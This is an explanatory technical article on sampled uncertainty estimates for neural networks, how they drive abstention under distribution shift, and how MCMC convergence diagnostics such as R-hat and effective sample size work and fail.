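# Sampled uncertainty estimates and abstention under distribution shift

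## How samples become an uncertainty score and a decision to abstain

Sampled uncertainty estimation is a family of machine learning methods for judging how much to trust a prediction. A system makes the same prediction many times, each time with different network weights or, in a language model, by sampling a new answer, and measures how much the results disagree. It can then use that measure to decide whether to answer or abstain, which means withholding an answer or passing the input to a person. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives two early examples of where this might help: a post office that sorts letters by zip code, and a nuclear power plant where an automated system controls critical equipment.

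Most classifying networks end with a softmax, which turns raw scores for the possible labels into positive numbers that sum to one. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons to doubt these numbers as probabilities. First, training aims at accurate labels. It penalises confident mistakes on the training data to some extent, but nothing ensures that a score of 99.9% means a higher chance of being right than a score of 95%. Second, the numbers must sum to one over the available labels, so a zip-code reader shown a squashed bug must still spread its whole probability over ten digits. Ideally, a classifier would be calibrated, so that about eight in ten of the eye scans to which it gives an 80% probability of disease really show it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that recent networks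 are often better calibrated than the older ones behind much of this literature, but that a calibrated network can still be confidently wrong once its inputs change.

### The posterior and the predictive distribution

Ordinary training searches for one good set of weights and ignores the rest. The Bayesian approach, which David MacKay and Radford Neal brought to neural networks in the 1990s, keeps every set of weights in play, each in proportion to its plausibility. Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data. The approach starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over weights before any data arrive; the usual choice is a Gaussian of equal width for every weight. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data and the prior:

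$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. The denominator is the likelihood averaged over all weights under the prior, and nobody can compute it for a network of useful size.

For a new input $x$ with unknown label $y$, each set of weights yields its own prediction $p(y \mid x, w)$. The predictive distribution averages these predictions over the posterior:

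$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Averaging predictions matters where the training data don't settle the answer. Two networks can fit the same thousand eye scans equally well and still disagree on a scan from an unfamiliar camera. A single trained network gives only one of the two answers, with whatever confidence it happens to have. The average is less confident where they differ. As training data accumulate, the posterior narrows and this disagreement fades.

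The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so in practice an average over $S$ draws $w_1, \dots, w_S$ stands in for it:

$$\hat p_S(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

If the draws are independent, the typical error of this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, so four times as many draws halve it. The error that remains at any finite $S$ is called Monte Carlo error. Reducing it takes more computation at prediction time, since each draw needs its own run of the network on $x$. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who argue for wider use of sampling in *Position*, put the time for recent sampled networks at up to 1,000 times that of a single network, even after spreading the work over several processor cores.

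### Where the draws come from

The formula assumes draws from the posterior. Most of the methods in use sample something else.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) comes nearest to meeting the assumption. It does not need the value of $p(D)$, because this denominator cancels when the sampler compares the posterior at two sets of weights, leaving only the product $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ to compute at each. The sampler moves randomly from one set of weights to the next, under rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. Each draw depends on the one before, so the draws form a chain. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a version that takes longer steps. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and computes its path across the density surface in many small increments. An accept-or-reject test at the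 end corrects for the errors that the increments introduce.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on image and text classifiers, using the whole training set for every gradient. They spread the computation over 512 specialised processors, and one draw could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. They presented the method as a way to study the posterior and did not claim that it suited everyday use.

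Stochastic-gradient MCMC reduces computation by estimating each gradient from a small batch of data. The best-known version also adds noise of a chosen size. Most variants skip the accept-or-reject test, and the randomness of the batches shifts the distribution that the chain converges to. Izmailov and colleagues consider these methods fundamentally biased for both reasons. Sommer and Rügamer think the worry about the missing test is overdone. They argue that, with small enough steps, bad starting points and too few draws usually do more harm than the error from taking finite steps. They may well be right, but they say less about the noise from the batches, and measuring the bias in a given network requires comparison with a better sampler.

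Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, commonly Gaussians that treat every weight as independent. It adjusts the means and widths until the fit is as close as the family allows. Draws from the fitted distribution are independent and take little compute. The Laplace approximation is simpler. It takes a network after ordinary training and places a Gaussian on its weights, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where the loss rises steeply. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, fitted a Laplace approximation over all the weights of a public 18-layer image classifier without retraining it. Both approximations usually sit around a single mode, a region of high posterior density with low density around it, whereas the posterior of a large network has many modes. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude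 that variational networks systematically understate the disagreement between different solutions.

Monte Carlo dropout adapts dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step to discourage overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani left dropout on at prediction time, ran the network repeatedly with fresh random masks over the same trained weights, and averaged the results. They derived the procedure as a variational approximation to the posterior of a related model, the deep Gaussian process, and described the distribution of masked weights as highly multimodal, since each unit is either present or absent. Gillis and Trappenberg, drawing on 2020 work by Fort and colleagues, place all the masked networks around one mode of the loss. The two descriptions are compatible because the many masks all apply to a single trained solution. That shared solution is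 the greater concern for abstention, because the masked networks are likely to repeat its mistakes.

Deep ensembles instead train several networks from scratch. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained each member on the full dataset from its own random start, with the data in random order, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They recommended five members as a default. They presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, but researchers have since disagreed about whether it is itself Bayesian. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, built a theory that covers both. Sommer and Rügamer accept an ensemble as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Yet when Izmailov and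 colleagues compared predictions with those of HMC, the ensembles' predictions were about as close as those of a standard stochastic-gradient sampler and closer than those of standard variational inference. Whether a method is formally Bayesian is therefore a weak guide to how close its predictions are to the posterior's.

With language models, the samples are usually answers generated by one network with fixed weights. The answers vary because the model picks each next word at random according to its predicted probabilities. Their disagreement therefore measures variation in that network's output, not directly how the weights might have differed under another training run.

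| Source of the draws | Distribution that the draws come from | Do they form a chain? | What R-hat and effective sample size (ESS) can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | The posterior, if the chain runs long enough | Yes | Agreement between chains, and the precision of averages over them |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | A distribution near the posterior, with a bias from batch noise and finite steps | Yes | The same, but without any view of the bias |
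| Variational approximation | A fitted distribution of simple shape | No; independent draws | Nothing useful: ESS equals the number of draws |
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian around one trained network | No; independent draws | Nothing useful, for the same reason |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random masks over one set of trained weights | No; independent passes | Nothing useful, for the same reason |
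| Deep ensemble | End points of separate training runs | No; one network per run | Nothing: a single end point has no variation within a chain |
| Sampled answers | Answers of one fixed language model to one prompt | No, if the model generates each answer afresh | Nothing about the weights |

R-hat compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each one, and ESS reduces the number of draws to account for correlation between neighbouring draws. Both require chains. If a thousand dropout passes were split into four groups, R-hat across the groups would be near 1 however badly the masks represented the posterior, because all four groups come from the same distribution. A value near 1 is evidence only if the chains could have produced different results. Sommer and Rügamer favour a hybrid in which each member of a deep ensemble provides the starting point for its own chain,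 which makes both diagnostics useful again.

### Turning draws into a confidence score

To decide whether to answer, the system must reduce the draws for an input to a single confidence score. The simplest choice is the top averaged probability, $\max_y \hat p_S(y \mid x)$. Its counterpart for a single network is the largest softmax output, which *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes as the standard baseline since work by Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2017.

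Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of all the labels:

$$H[\hat p_S] = -\sum_y \hat p_S(y \mid x) \log_2 \hat p_S(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels, the maximum is one bit. High entropy means low confidence, so a system that uses entropy as a confidence score reverses its sign.

Neither quantity separates draws that agree on an uncertain label from draws that contradict each other. Mutual information between the label and the weights does. Its estimate from $S$ draws is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

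$$I(y; w \mid x, D) \approx H[\hat p_S] - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H[p(y \mid x, w_s)]$$

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets mutual information as the drop in uncertainty about the label that would follow from learning the weights. The literature calls this epistemic uncertainty, ignorance about the model that more data could reduce. It calls the average entropy of the sampled networks' predictions aleatoric uncertainty, noise in the data that more training data would not remove. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) points out that a single network always has zero mutual information, however strange the input, because there are no other sampled predictions to compare with its own.

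Two eye scans show the difference. The first is blurred but comes from the usual camera, and three draws each put the probability of disease at 65%. The second is sharp but comes from a camera that was not in the training data, and two draws put the probability at 95% while the third puts it at 5%.

| | Blurred scan | Scan from a new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease in each draw | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 |
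| Top averaged probability | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Average entropy of the draws (bits) | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The two scans have the same averaged probabilities, so their top averaged probability and predictive entropy are also the same. For the blurred scan, all the uncertainty is within the draws. Each network's own prediction is uncertain, and more training scans of the same quality would not reduce that uncertainty. For the scan from the new camera, most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the networks' predictions, and labelled scans from that camera could show which network is right.

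A system that abstains to avoid errors should treat both scans alike, as the top averaged probability does. A system that used only mutual information would answer "disease" on every scan like the blurred one, and if the 65% is accurate, 35% of those answers would be wrong. Mutual information is more useful for deciding what to do next, such as which scans to send for labelling.

Some systems keep even less of each draw, recording only its highest-scoring label as a vote. On the blurred scan, every vote is for the same label even though the label is uncertain. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026), which studies a classifier that votes on randomly reconstructed images, states that the long-run share of votes for a class is not the probability that the class is true.

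Mutual information also has faults. Suppose three draws give disease 50%, 65% and 80%. A doctor would call that a real difference of opinion, but the mutual information is only 0.05 bits, because each draw is unsure. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this weakness, which Wimmer and colleagues identified in 2023, and review measures that compare the draws pair by pair. One of them averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution substitutes for another. It gives about 1.7 bits for the new camera, but it has no upper limit, so a single draw that assigns almost no probability to a label can dominate the score. A version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds one bit, avoids that problem but reacts less to disagreement. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists further objections, including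 that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty perform little better than chance when the data contain appreciable noise.

Gillis and Trappenberg treat the distinction between noise and ignorance as a convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of model and the features the modeller chooses. If the network also receives the patient's age and medical history, some of what looked like irreducible noise in the blurred scan may go away.

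When the target is a quantity, such as a blood-sugar level, variance replaces entropy. Each draw gives a mean and a variance. The average of the variances measures noise, and the variance of the means measures ignorance.

### Threshold, coverage and selective risk

A score becomes a decision through a threshold $\tau$. In the terms of *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a selective classifier is a pair: a classifier $h$ that proposes a label, and a function that assigns a confidence score $\kappa(x)$. The system answers when $\kappa(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe how it does:

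$$\text{coverage} = P(\kappa(X) \ge \tau), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(h(X) \ne Y \mid \kappa(X) \ge \tau)$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 scans, the system answers 800, and 24 of the answers are wrong. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 3%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks inputs well, lowers the risk too; plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. (In the literature on conformal prediction, which outputs sets of labels, "coverage" has an unrelated meaning: the share of sets that contain the true label.)

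In 1970 Chow derived the best rule for a classifier that can abstain. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $c$, the classifier should answer whenever the probability of its top label is at least $1 - c$. El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the risk–coverage framework in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017, using a single network's softmax output as the score. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they reached a top-5 error of 2% at 60% coverage, meaning that the network answered for 60% of the images and the right label was missing from its five best guesses for 2% of those.

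Chow's rule requires correct probabilities, but a common way of setting the threshold depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes this method, which fixes a target coverage $c$ and sets the threshold at the $(1-c)\cdot 100$th percentile of the scores on held-out data. For 80% coverage, one held-out input in five scores below the threshold. Scores that overstate every probability can still work well for abstention if the lowest-scoring inputs are the ones the classifier gets wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm instead targets the error rate directly. As *ShiftGuard* (2026) summarises it, the algorithm picks a threshold whose selective risk stays below a chosen bound, using a binomial confidence interval to allow for the finite number of held-out inputs.

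### The main kinds of distribution shift

All of these procedures rely on the held-out data resembling the inputs the system will receive. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the two, and it takes several forms.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that is trained on data from San Francisco and then has to drive through snow in Boston. They also describe a retinal classifier that is moved to a hospital with different scanning equipment, where the same disease looks somewhat different in the images. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, as when a screening tool built in a specialist clinic, where most patients are ill, is used in general practice. The relation between input and label can also change. If doctors change the criteria for diagnosing a disease,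 a label that was correct for a scan can become wrong.

Inputs may also belong to none of the known classes. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls this semantic shift and contrasts it with covariate shift, which it considers critical and underexplored for selective classification. Any answer is wrong for an input from an unknown class, so the confidence score only has to indicate that the input is foreign. Under covariate shift, the classifier still gets many unfamiliar inputs right, so abstaining on all of them would be safe but nearly useless. The score then has to distinguish the unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right.

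### Four places where error enters

Suppose the system uses the top averaged probability. Four quantities help to locate what can go wrong with it. Let $\hat p_S$ be the average over $S$ draws for some label, and $p_q$ the value that this average would approach if the sampler went on drawing from the same distribution $q$ for ever. Let $p_{\text{post}}$ be the exact predictive probability under the posterior, and $p^*$ the actual frequency of the label among inputs like $x$. Then

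$$\hat p_S - p^* = (\hat p_S - p_q) + (p_q - p_{\text{post}}) + (p_{\text{post}} - p^*)$$

The bracket $\hat p_S - p_q$ is the error from taking too few draws. For the scan from the new camera, the three draws average 0.65 with a standard error of about 0.30, which is too imprecise to show whether the long-run average lies above or below a threshold of 0.8. More draws reduce this error, and Denoodt and Hess's method keeps drawing until the answer is clear, with a guarantee on the error. The guarantee applies to the average under the approximation that the draws come from, here a Laplace approximation, and does not extend to the posterior.

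The term $p_q - p_{\text{post}}$ is the error from sampling the approximation instead of the posterior. Its sources include a variational fit that covers only one of many modes, the bias of a stochastic-gradient sampler, and a chain that has not yet moved far from its starting point. Drawing more dropout masks or Laplace samples does not reduce this error.

The remaining term, $p_{\text{post}} - p^*$, arises because the model is wrong, meaning that its architecture, likelihood and prior together fail to describe how the data arose. Rudner and Toner write that Bayesian inference is guaranteed to represent a model's predictive uncertainty accurately, and that the guarantee no longer holds once the inference is approximate. That guarantee applies only to the uncertainty implied by the model's own assumptions, not to how often the model errs in a hospital that those assumptions do not fit. Lakshminarayanan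 and colleagues had already warned that even exact averaging over the posterior need not be robust to a wrong model when the domain shifts. Izmailov and colleagues' results with HMC supported this warning. Their networks did better than standard training and deep ensembles on ordinary test data, but surprisingly badly under shift. The bracketed terms can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a cruder sampler may by luck land closer to the truth than a faithful one. Good benchmark results are therefore poor evidence that a method has approximated the posterior well.

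The remaining source of error is a threshold set on other data, which can cause errors even when every probability is right. Suppose a clinic sets a threshold of $\tau = 0.8$ on the top averaged probability because selective risk on its held-out scans was 3%. Most of those scans were easy and scored far above 0.8. At a second clinic, the patients are harder to diagnose, and most of the scans that pass the threshold score just above it. Even with accurate probabilities, those answers can be wrong almost 20% of the time, so selective risk can rise from 3% towards 20%.

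Convergence diagnostics address only errors from too few draws and from draws that come from the wrong distribution. ESS addresses the first. R-hat can reveal chains that have settled in different regions, but it misses a bias that all the chains share. Neither diagnostic uses labels from the inputs the system will meet after deployment, so neither can detect a wrong model or an outdated threshold. Even for sampling errors, they can detect a problem but not rule one out. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for more sampling, concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation.

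## How convergence diagnostics and effective sample size work

Statisticians use R-hat and effective sample size (ESS) to check MCMC in ordinary statistical models, many of which have only a few dozen parameters. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed R-hat in 1992, and it became probably the most widely used convergence diagnostic. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) name six software packages that recommend R-hat as the primary check and estimate that these packages have hundreds of thousands of users combined. They also found serious flaws in R-hat.

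Both diagnostics apply to one number at a time, written here as $\theta$. It can be a model parameter or anything computed from the parameters, such as the predicted probability of disease for one eye scan.

### R-hat as a ratio of two variance estimates

Suppose that $M$ chains each supply $N$ draws of $\theta$, after the user has discarded an initial stretch of each chain as warm-up. Write $\bar\theta_m$ for the mean of chain $m$, $s_m^2$ for its sample variance, and $\bar\theta$ for the mean of all the draws. The within-chain variance $W$ and the between-chain variance $B$ are

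$$W = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m^2, \qquad B = \frac{N}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\bar\theta_m - \bar\theta)^2$$

On average, $W$ is smaller than the posterior variance $\sigma^2$. A chain that moves slowly covers only part of the posterior in $N$ steps, so its draws cluster around their own mean. Vats and Knudson (2018), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, give the size of the shortfall for a chain that is already sampling from the posterior:

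$$E(s_m^2) = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar\theta_m)\right)$$

Solving for $\sigma^2$ shows what to add back, namely the variance of a chain's mean. The spread of the means across chains gives an estimate of it, $B/N$. With that correction, the second estimate of the posterior variance and R-hat itself are

$$\widehat{\mathrm{var}}^+ = \frac{N-1}{N}W + \frac{B}{N}, \qquad \hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{var}}^+}{W}}$$

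If the chains start from widely scattered points, $\widehat{\mathrm{var}}^+$ is too large at first while $W$ is too small. If the sampler works, both approach $\sigma^2$ as the chains grow longer, and R-hat falls towards 1.

Suppose two long chains each have variance 1, but one has mean 0 and the other has mean 1. The overall mean is 0.5, so $B/N = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. The corrected variance is then 1.5, and R-hat is $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22. The means are a full standard deviation apart, so a plot would clearly show that the chains disagree. But R-hat is only 0.22 above its ideal value of 1, so a useful threshold has to be very close to 1.

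For many years, the usual limit for R-hat was 1.1. Gelman and Rubin interpreted R-hat as the factor by which the spread of the draws might still shrink if the simulation ran forever, so at 1.1 a longer run seemed to offer little. Vehtari and colleagues abandon this interpretation. Early in a run, all the chains can move to the centre of the distribution before they spread out again, and R-hat can then dip below 1.1 well before the chains have converged.

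### Failures of the original version and their repairs

Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one of them faulty, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. In one version, the faulty chain had a third of the variance of the others, as if it had never reached the tails. In another, all the chains followed a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean or variance. The faulty chain was shifted two units to the right of the rest. R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in every run of both versions.

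The formula explains both failures. $B$ depends only on the chains' means, so chains with equal means and unequal variances give an R-hat near 1. In the Cauchy case, a few enormous draws inflate $W$ so much that a shift of two units has almost no effect on R-hat.

R-hat can also miss a drift shared by all the chains. If they all move slowly in the same direction at the same rate, their means over the whole run agree. Split R-hat cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a drift appears as a difference between the first and second halves. It was already standard before 2019, but it also failed to detect the faults in the two simulations above.

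Rank-normalising limits the effect of heavy tails. It pools the draws from all the chains, ranks them, and replaces each draw with the value typical of that rank in a Gaussian sample. If the largest draw is one million, only its rank affects the result. The result is also the same for $\theta$ as for its logarithm.

Folding deals with chains that have unequal variances. It replaces each draw with its distance from the median of all the draws, then computes R-hat on those distances. A chain that is too narrow has shorter distances, so a difference in spread becomes a difference in means, which R-hat can detect. Vehtari and colleagues compute the rank-normalised split R-hat with and without folding and report the larger value.

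They also measured how large a fault must be before R-hat crosses a given limit, using four chains of independent Gaussian draws:

| Fault | Detected with a limit of 1.01 | Detected with a limit of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains share a linear trend | Trend makes up at least 2% of the total variance | At least 30% |
| One chain has a different mean | Shift of at least a third of a standard deviation | At least one standard deviation |
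| One chain is too narrow (after folding) | Its standard deviation is below three quarters of the others' | Below one quarter |

They recommend at least four chains and an R-hat below 1.01, based on this evidence and their experience with users' models. They acknowledge that the improved R-hat still has gaps. *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) describes how to construct chains that follow different distributions but whose averages agree both before and after folding. Such chains are artificial, but they show that the improved R-hat compares only a couple of averages, not whole distributions.

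### Effective sample size and its standard error

Chains can agree perfectly and still supply too few draws for a precise average, because neighbouring draws are correlated. Write $\rho_t$ for the autocorrelation at lag $t$, which is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart in the same chain. Then

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{MN}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t}$$

The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the average. Vats and Knudson use a chain in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise. Its autocorrelation at lag $t$ is $0.95^t$, so the denominator is $(1+0.95)/(1-0.95) = 39$. Ten thousand draws from this chain estimate the average about as precisely as 256 independent draws.

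The Markov chain central limit theorem turns ESS into a standard error. If $\mu$ is the posterior mean of $\theta$, then for a long chain

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\bar\theta_m - \mu) \;\to\; \mathcal N\!\left(0,\; \sigma^2\Big(1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t\Big)\right)$$

where the arrow means that the distribution on the left approaches the Gaussian on the right. The average over all the chains therefore has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{\mathrm{ESS}}$. With an ESS of 400, that is 5% of the posterior standard deviation.

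*On the Markov chain central limit theorem* lists several sets of conditions under which the theorem holds. Most combine a rate at which the chain must approach its long-run distribution with a limit on how extreme $\theta$ can be. If the distance to that distribution shrinks exponentially, $\theta$ needs little more than a finite variance. If $\theta$ is bounded, a slower rate is enough. A predicted probability always lies between 0 and 1, so for sampled classifiers the uncertain condition is whether the chain converges fast enough. Vehtari and colleagues regard agreement between chains from diverse starting points as the closest available empirical check of exponential convergence.

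The formula for effective sample size (ESS) assumes slightly more than the Markov chain central limit theorem does. In *Markov Chain CLTs*, Brown, Rosenthal and Zhou (2026) studied reversible chains, which are statistically the same whether run forwards or backwards. They showed that, for a quantity with finite variance, the theorem holds exactly when the limiting variance is finite, and that the sum of autocorrelations then gives the right value. They also constructed a non-reversible chain for which the theorem holds but the sum is undefined. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, an article on the precision of simulated averages, notes that Gelman and Rubin based R-hat on the same theorem, so using R-hat does not avoid these conditions.

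In practice, software has to estimate the autocorrelations from the draws. At long lags the estimates are mostly noise, so the software cuts the sum short. Vehtari and colleagues use a rule by Charles Geyer that adds the lags in pairs and stops before the first pair whose sum is not positive. Their estimate also includes the differences between chains:

$$\hat\rho_t = 1 - \frac{W - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} s_m^2\,\hat\rho_{t,m}}{\widehat{\mathrm{var}}^+}$$

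Here $\hat\rho_{t,m}$ is the autocorrelation within chain $m$. Suppose the two chains with means 0 and 1 each consist of independent draws around their own mean, so that every $\hat\rho_{t,m}$ is zero. The combined estimate is $1 - 1/1.5$, or a third, at every lag. The sum grows with each lag added, so the ESS is only a handful however long the chains are. Computing an ESS for each chain separately and adding the results would give the full $2N$ and miss the difference between the chains.

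It is easy to overlook variation between chains when computing effective sample size (ESS). The R package coda adds up the ESS of the separate chains, according to Vehtari and colleagues. *GIGA-Lens 2.0* (2026), a paper on astronomy software for modelling gravitational lenses, warns that the ESS function in TensorFlow Probability ignores variation between chains unless the user changes a default setting.

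ESS can also exceed the number of draws. Some chains tend to jump from one side of the mean to the other, so neighbouring errors cancel. The HMC sampler in Stan, a widely used package for Bayesian modelling, often does this when the posterior is close to Gaussian. The gain usually applies only to estimates of the mean, not to those of the variance or the tails.

#### Bulk and tail ESS

Because precision can vary greatly across a distribution, Vehtari and colleagues report two ESS values. Bulk ESS is computed from the rank-normalised draws and indicates how well the chains have covered the centre of the distribution. Because it relies on ranks, it is defined even when the mean does not exist, but it does not directly give the standard error of the mean. Tail ESS is the smaller of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. To compute each of these, they replace every draw with 1 if it lies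 below the quantile and 0 otherwise, then calculate the ESS of the resulting ones and zeros.

In a Cauchy example with 50 variables, four chains with 1,000 saved draws each gave a tail ESS of only 34 for the worst variable. Rewriting each variable as a combination of two others with thin tails raised every ESS above 400 and brought every R-hat below 1.01, without changing the target distribution. The estimated quantiles became stable, but the estimated means still varied widely because the Cauchy distribution has no mean.

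They recommend a total ESS of at least 400, or about 50 effective draws for each of the eight half-chains in a four-chain run. With fewer, the variance and autocorrelation estimates that the diagnostics use are too noisy to trust. Whether a standard error of 5% is small enough depends on the application, and they leave that judgement to the user.

Estimates can be wrong even when ESS is above 400 and R-hat is below 1.01. Vehtari and colleagues show this with a standard teaching model of treatment effects in eight schools, whose posterior narrows into a funnel that HMC has trouble entering. A run of ordinary length gave a bulk ESS of 67 for the variation between schools, a clear warning. They then ran each chain for 400,000 steps, discarded the first half and kept every 200th draw of the rest. Both diagnostics now looked fine, but the estimated mean was still more than three standard deviations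 from the one obtained with a better form of the model. All four chains had failed in the narrow part of the funnel, and keeping only every 200th draw had removed the long runs of identical values that would have revealed this. Histograms of each chain's ranks did show the problem, as did warnings specific to HMC. The diagnostics can also look fine when all the chains have missed the same mode.

### The link between R-hat and ESS

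When all the chains sample from the same distribution, R-hat and ESS measure nearly the same thing. Each chain has an effective sample of $\mathrm{ESS}/M$ draws, so the variance of its mean is $M\sigma^2/\mathrm{ESS}$. R-hat estimates exactly this variance with $B/N$. Substituting it into the formula for R-hat, and taking $W$ as roughly $\sigma^2$, gives

$$\hat R^2 \approx 1 + \frac{M}{\mathrm{ESS}}$$

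Vats and Knudson derived this relation and used it to criticise the old R-hat limit of 1.1. At that limit, $\mathrm{ESS}/M$ is $1/(1.1^2 - 1)$, or about 4.8 effective draws per chain, so four chains have about 19 in total.

| R-hat limit | Effective draws per chain | Total for four chains | Standard error, as a share of the posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 | 19 | 23% |
| 1.05 | 10 | 39 | 16% |
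| 1.01 | 50 | 199 | 7% |
| 1.005 | 100 | 399 | 5% |

In a random sample of 100 papers from 2017 that cited Gelman and Rubin, Vats and Knudson found that 43 used an R-hat cutoff of 1.1 and another ten used a looser one. They also show that chains can meet this cutoff too early. In their example, three chains of 150 steps each, with the first half discarded, gave an R-hat of 1.0053, but the estimated density looked nothing like the true one.

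One proposal is to choose the precision first and derive the R-hat limit from it. For a 95% confidence interval whose full width is a tenth of the posterior standard deviation, the required ESS is 1,537. With three chains, this corresponds to an R-hat of 1.000976.

The original R-hat is too noisy for such a strict limit. It estimates the variance of a chain's mean from only $M$ means, one per chain, and with four chains the standard error of that estimate is about 80% of the true variance. In simulations with five of the strongly correlated chains described above, some runs passed almost immediately while others took more than 30,000 steps. Vats and Knudson therefore divide each chain into many blocks and estimate the variance from the block means, which is far less noisy and works even for a single chain.

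Vats and Knudson conclude that R-hat and ESS are equivalent when the aim is to estimate a mean. Vehtari and colleagues prefer to check separately whether the chains have mixed and whether there are enough effective draws. The algebra supports Vats and Knudson as long as the chains all sample from the same distribution. But a single chain stuck in one region can have low autocorrelation and a high ESS, and its draws may give no sign of the rest of the posterior, so there is still good reason to run several chains.

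#### The cost of splitting

The current discussion concerns the price of one of the repairs. Bob Carpenter (2026), in *The high cost of split R-hat*, notes that splitting doubles the number of chains in the formula without adding any effective draws, so that

$$\hat R_{\text{split}}^2 \approx 1 + \frac{2M}{\mathrm{ESS}}$$

With four chains and an ESS of 400, R-hat is about 1.005 for whole chains and 1.01 for split ones, so a user with a fixed R-hat limit needs about twice as many draws after splitting. The two limits from Vehtari and colleagues, an R-hat of 1.01 and an ESS of 400, are therefore almost the same requirement for four well-mixed chains.

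Carpenter, who co-wrote that earlier paper, ran into the problem while building a sampler that updates R-hat after every step, for which splitting would require storing too many draws. He reports that Gelman remembers a single example, since lost, in which the split version caught a failure that the ordinary one missed. As far as he knows, nobody has seen this with the No-U-Turn Sampler, the self-tuning form of HMC that Stan uses. Simulations in which chains share a trend show that it can happen, so the disagreement is over how often real chains drift together. Anyone who stops splitting would need to lower the R-hat limit to about 1.005 to keep the same ESS. Carpenter considers an ESS of 400 somewhat conservative, since he seldom needs one far above 100, but he agrees that ESS is hard to estimate with fewer than about 50 effective draws per chain.

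The formula also shows why the usual R-hat limits suit a handful of chains but not a thousand. A limit of 1.01 requires 50 effective draws per chain even without splitting, so a thousand chains would need 50,000 in total, far more than are needed to estimate most averages. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of HMC, points to a nested form of R-hat by Margossian and colleagues for many short parallel chains.

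### Values reported without the square root

Some software and papers omit the square root and report $\widehat{\mathrm{var}}^+/W$ or something close to it. Near 1, this doubles the distance from 1. The same four chains with an ESS of 400 can therefore yield any of these values:

| | Whole chains | Split chains |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root | 1.005 | 1.01 |
| Without the square root | 1.01 | 1.02 |

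The discrepancy goes back to a 1998 paper by Brooks and Gelman, which used variances, while Gelman's later textbook used standard deviations. The documentation of TensorFlow's *tfp.mcmc.potential_scale_reduction* defines R-hat as a ratio of variances and mentions 1.2 as a common limit. The square root of that limit is about 1.095, close to the textbook's 1.1. A user who applied 1.2 to R-hat values that were already square roots would accept chains with only two effective draws each. Nine of the 100 papers in Vats and Knudson's sample used 1.2, but it is unclear from the count alone which formula they meant.

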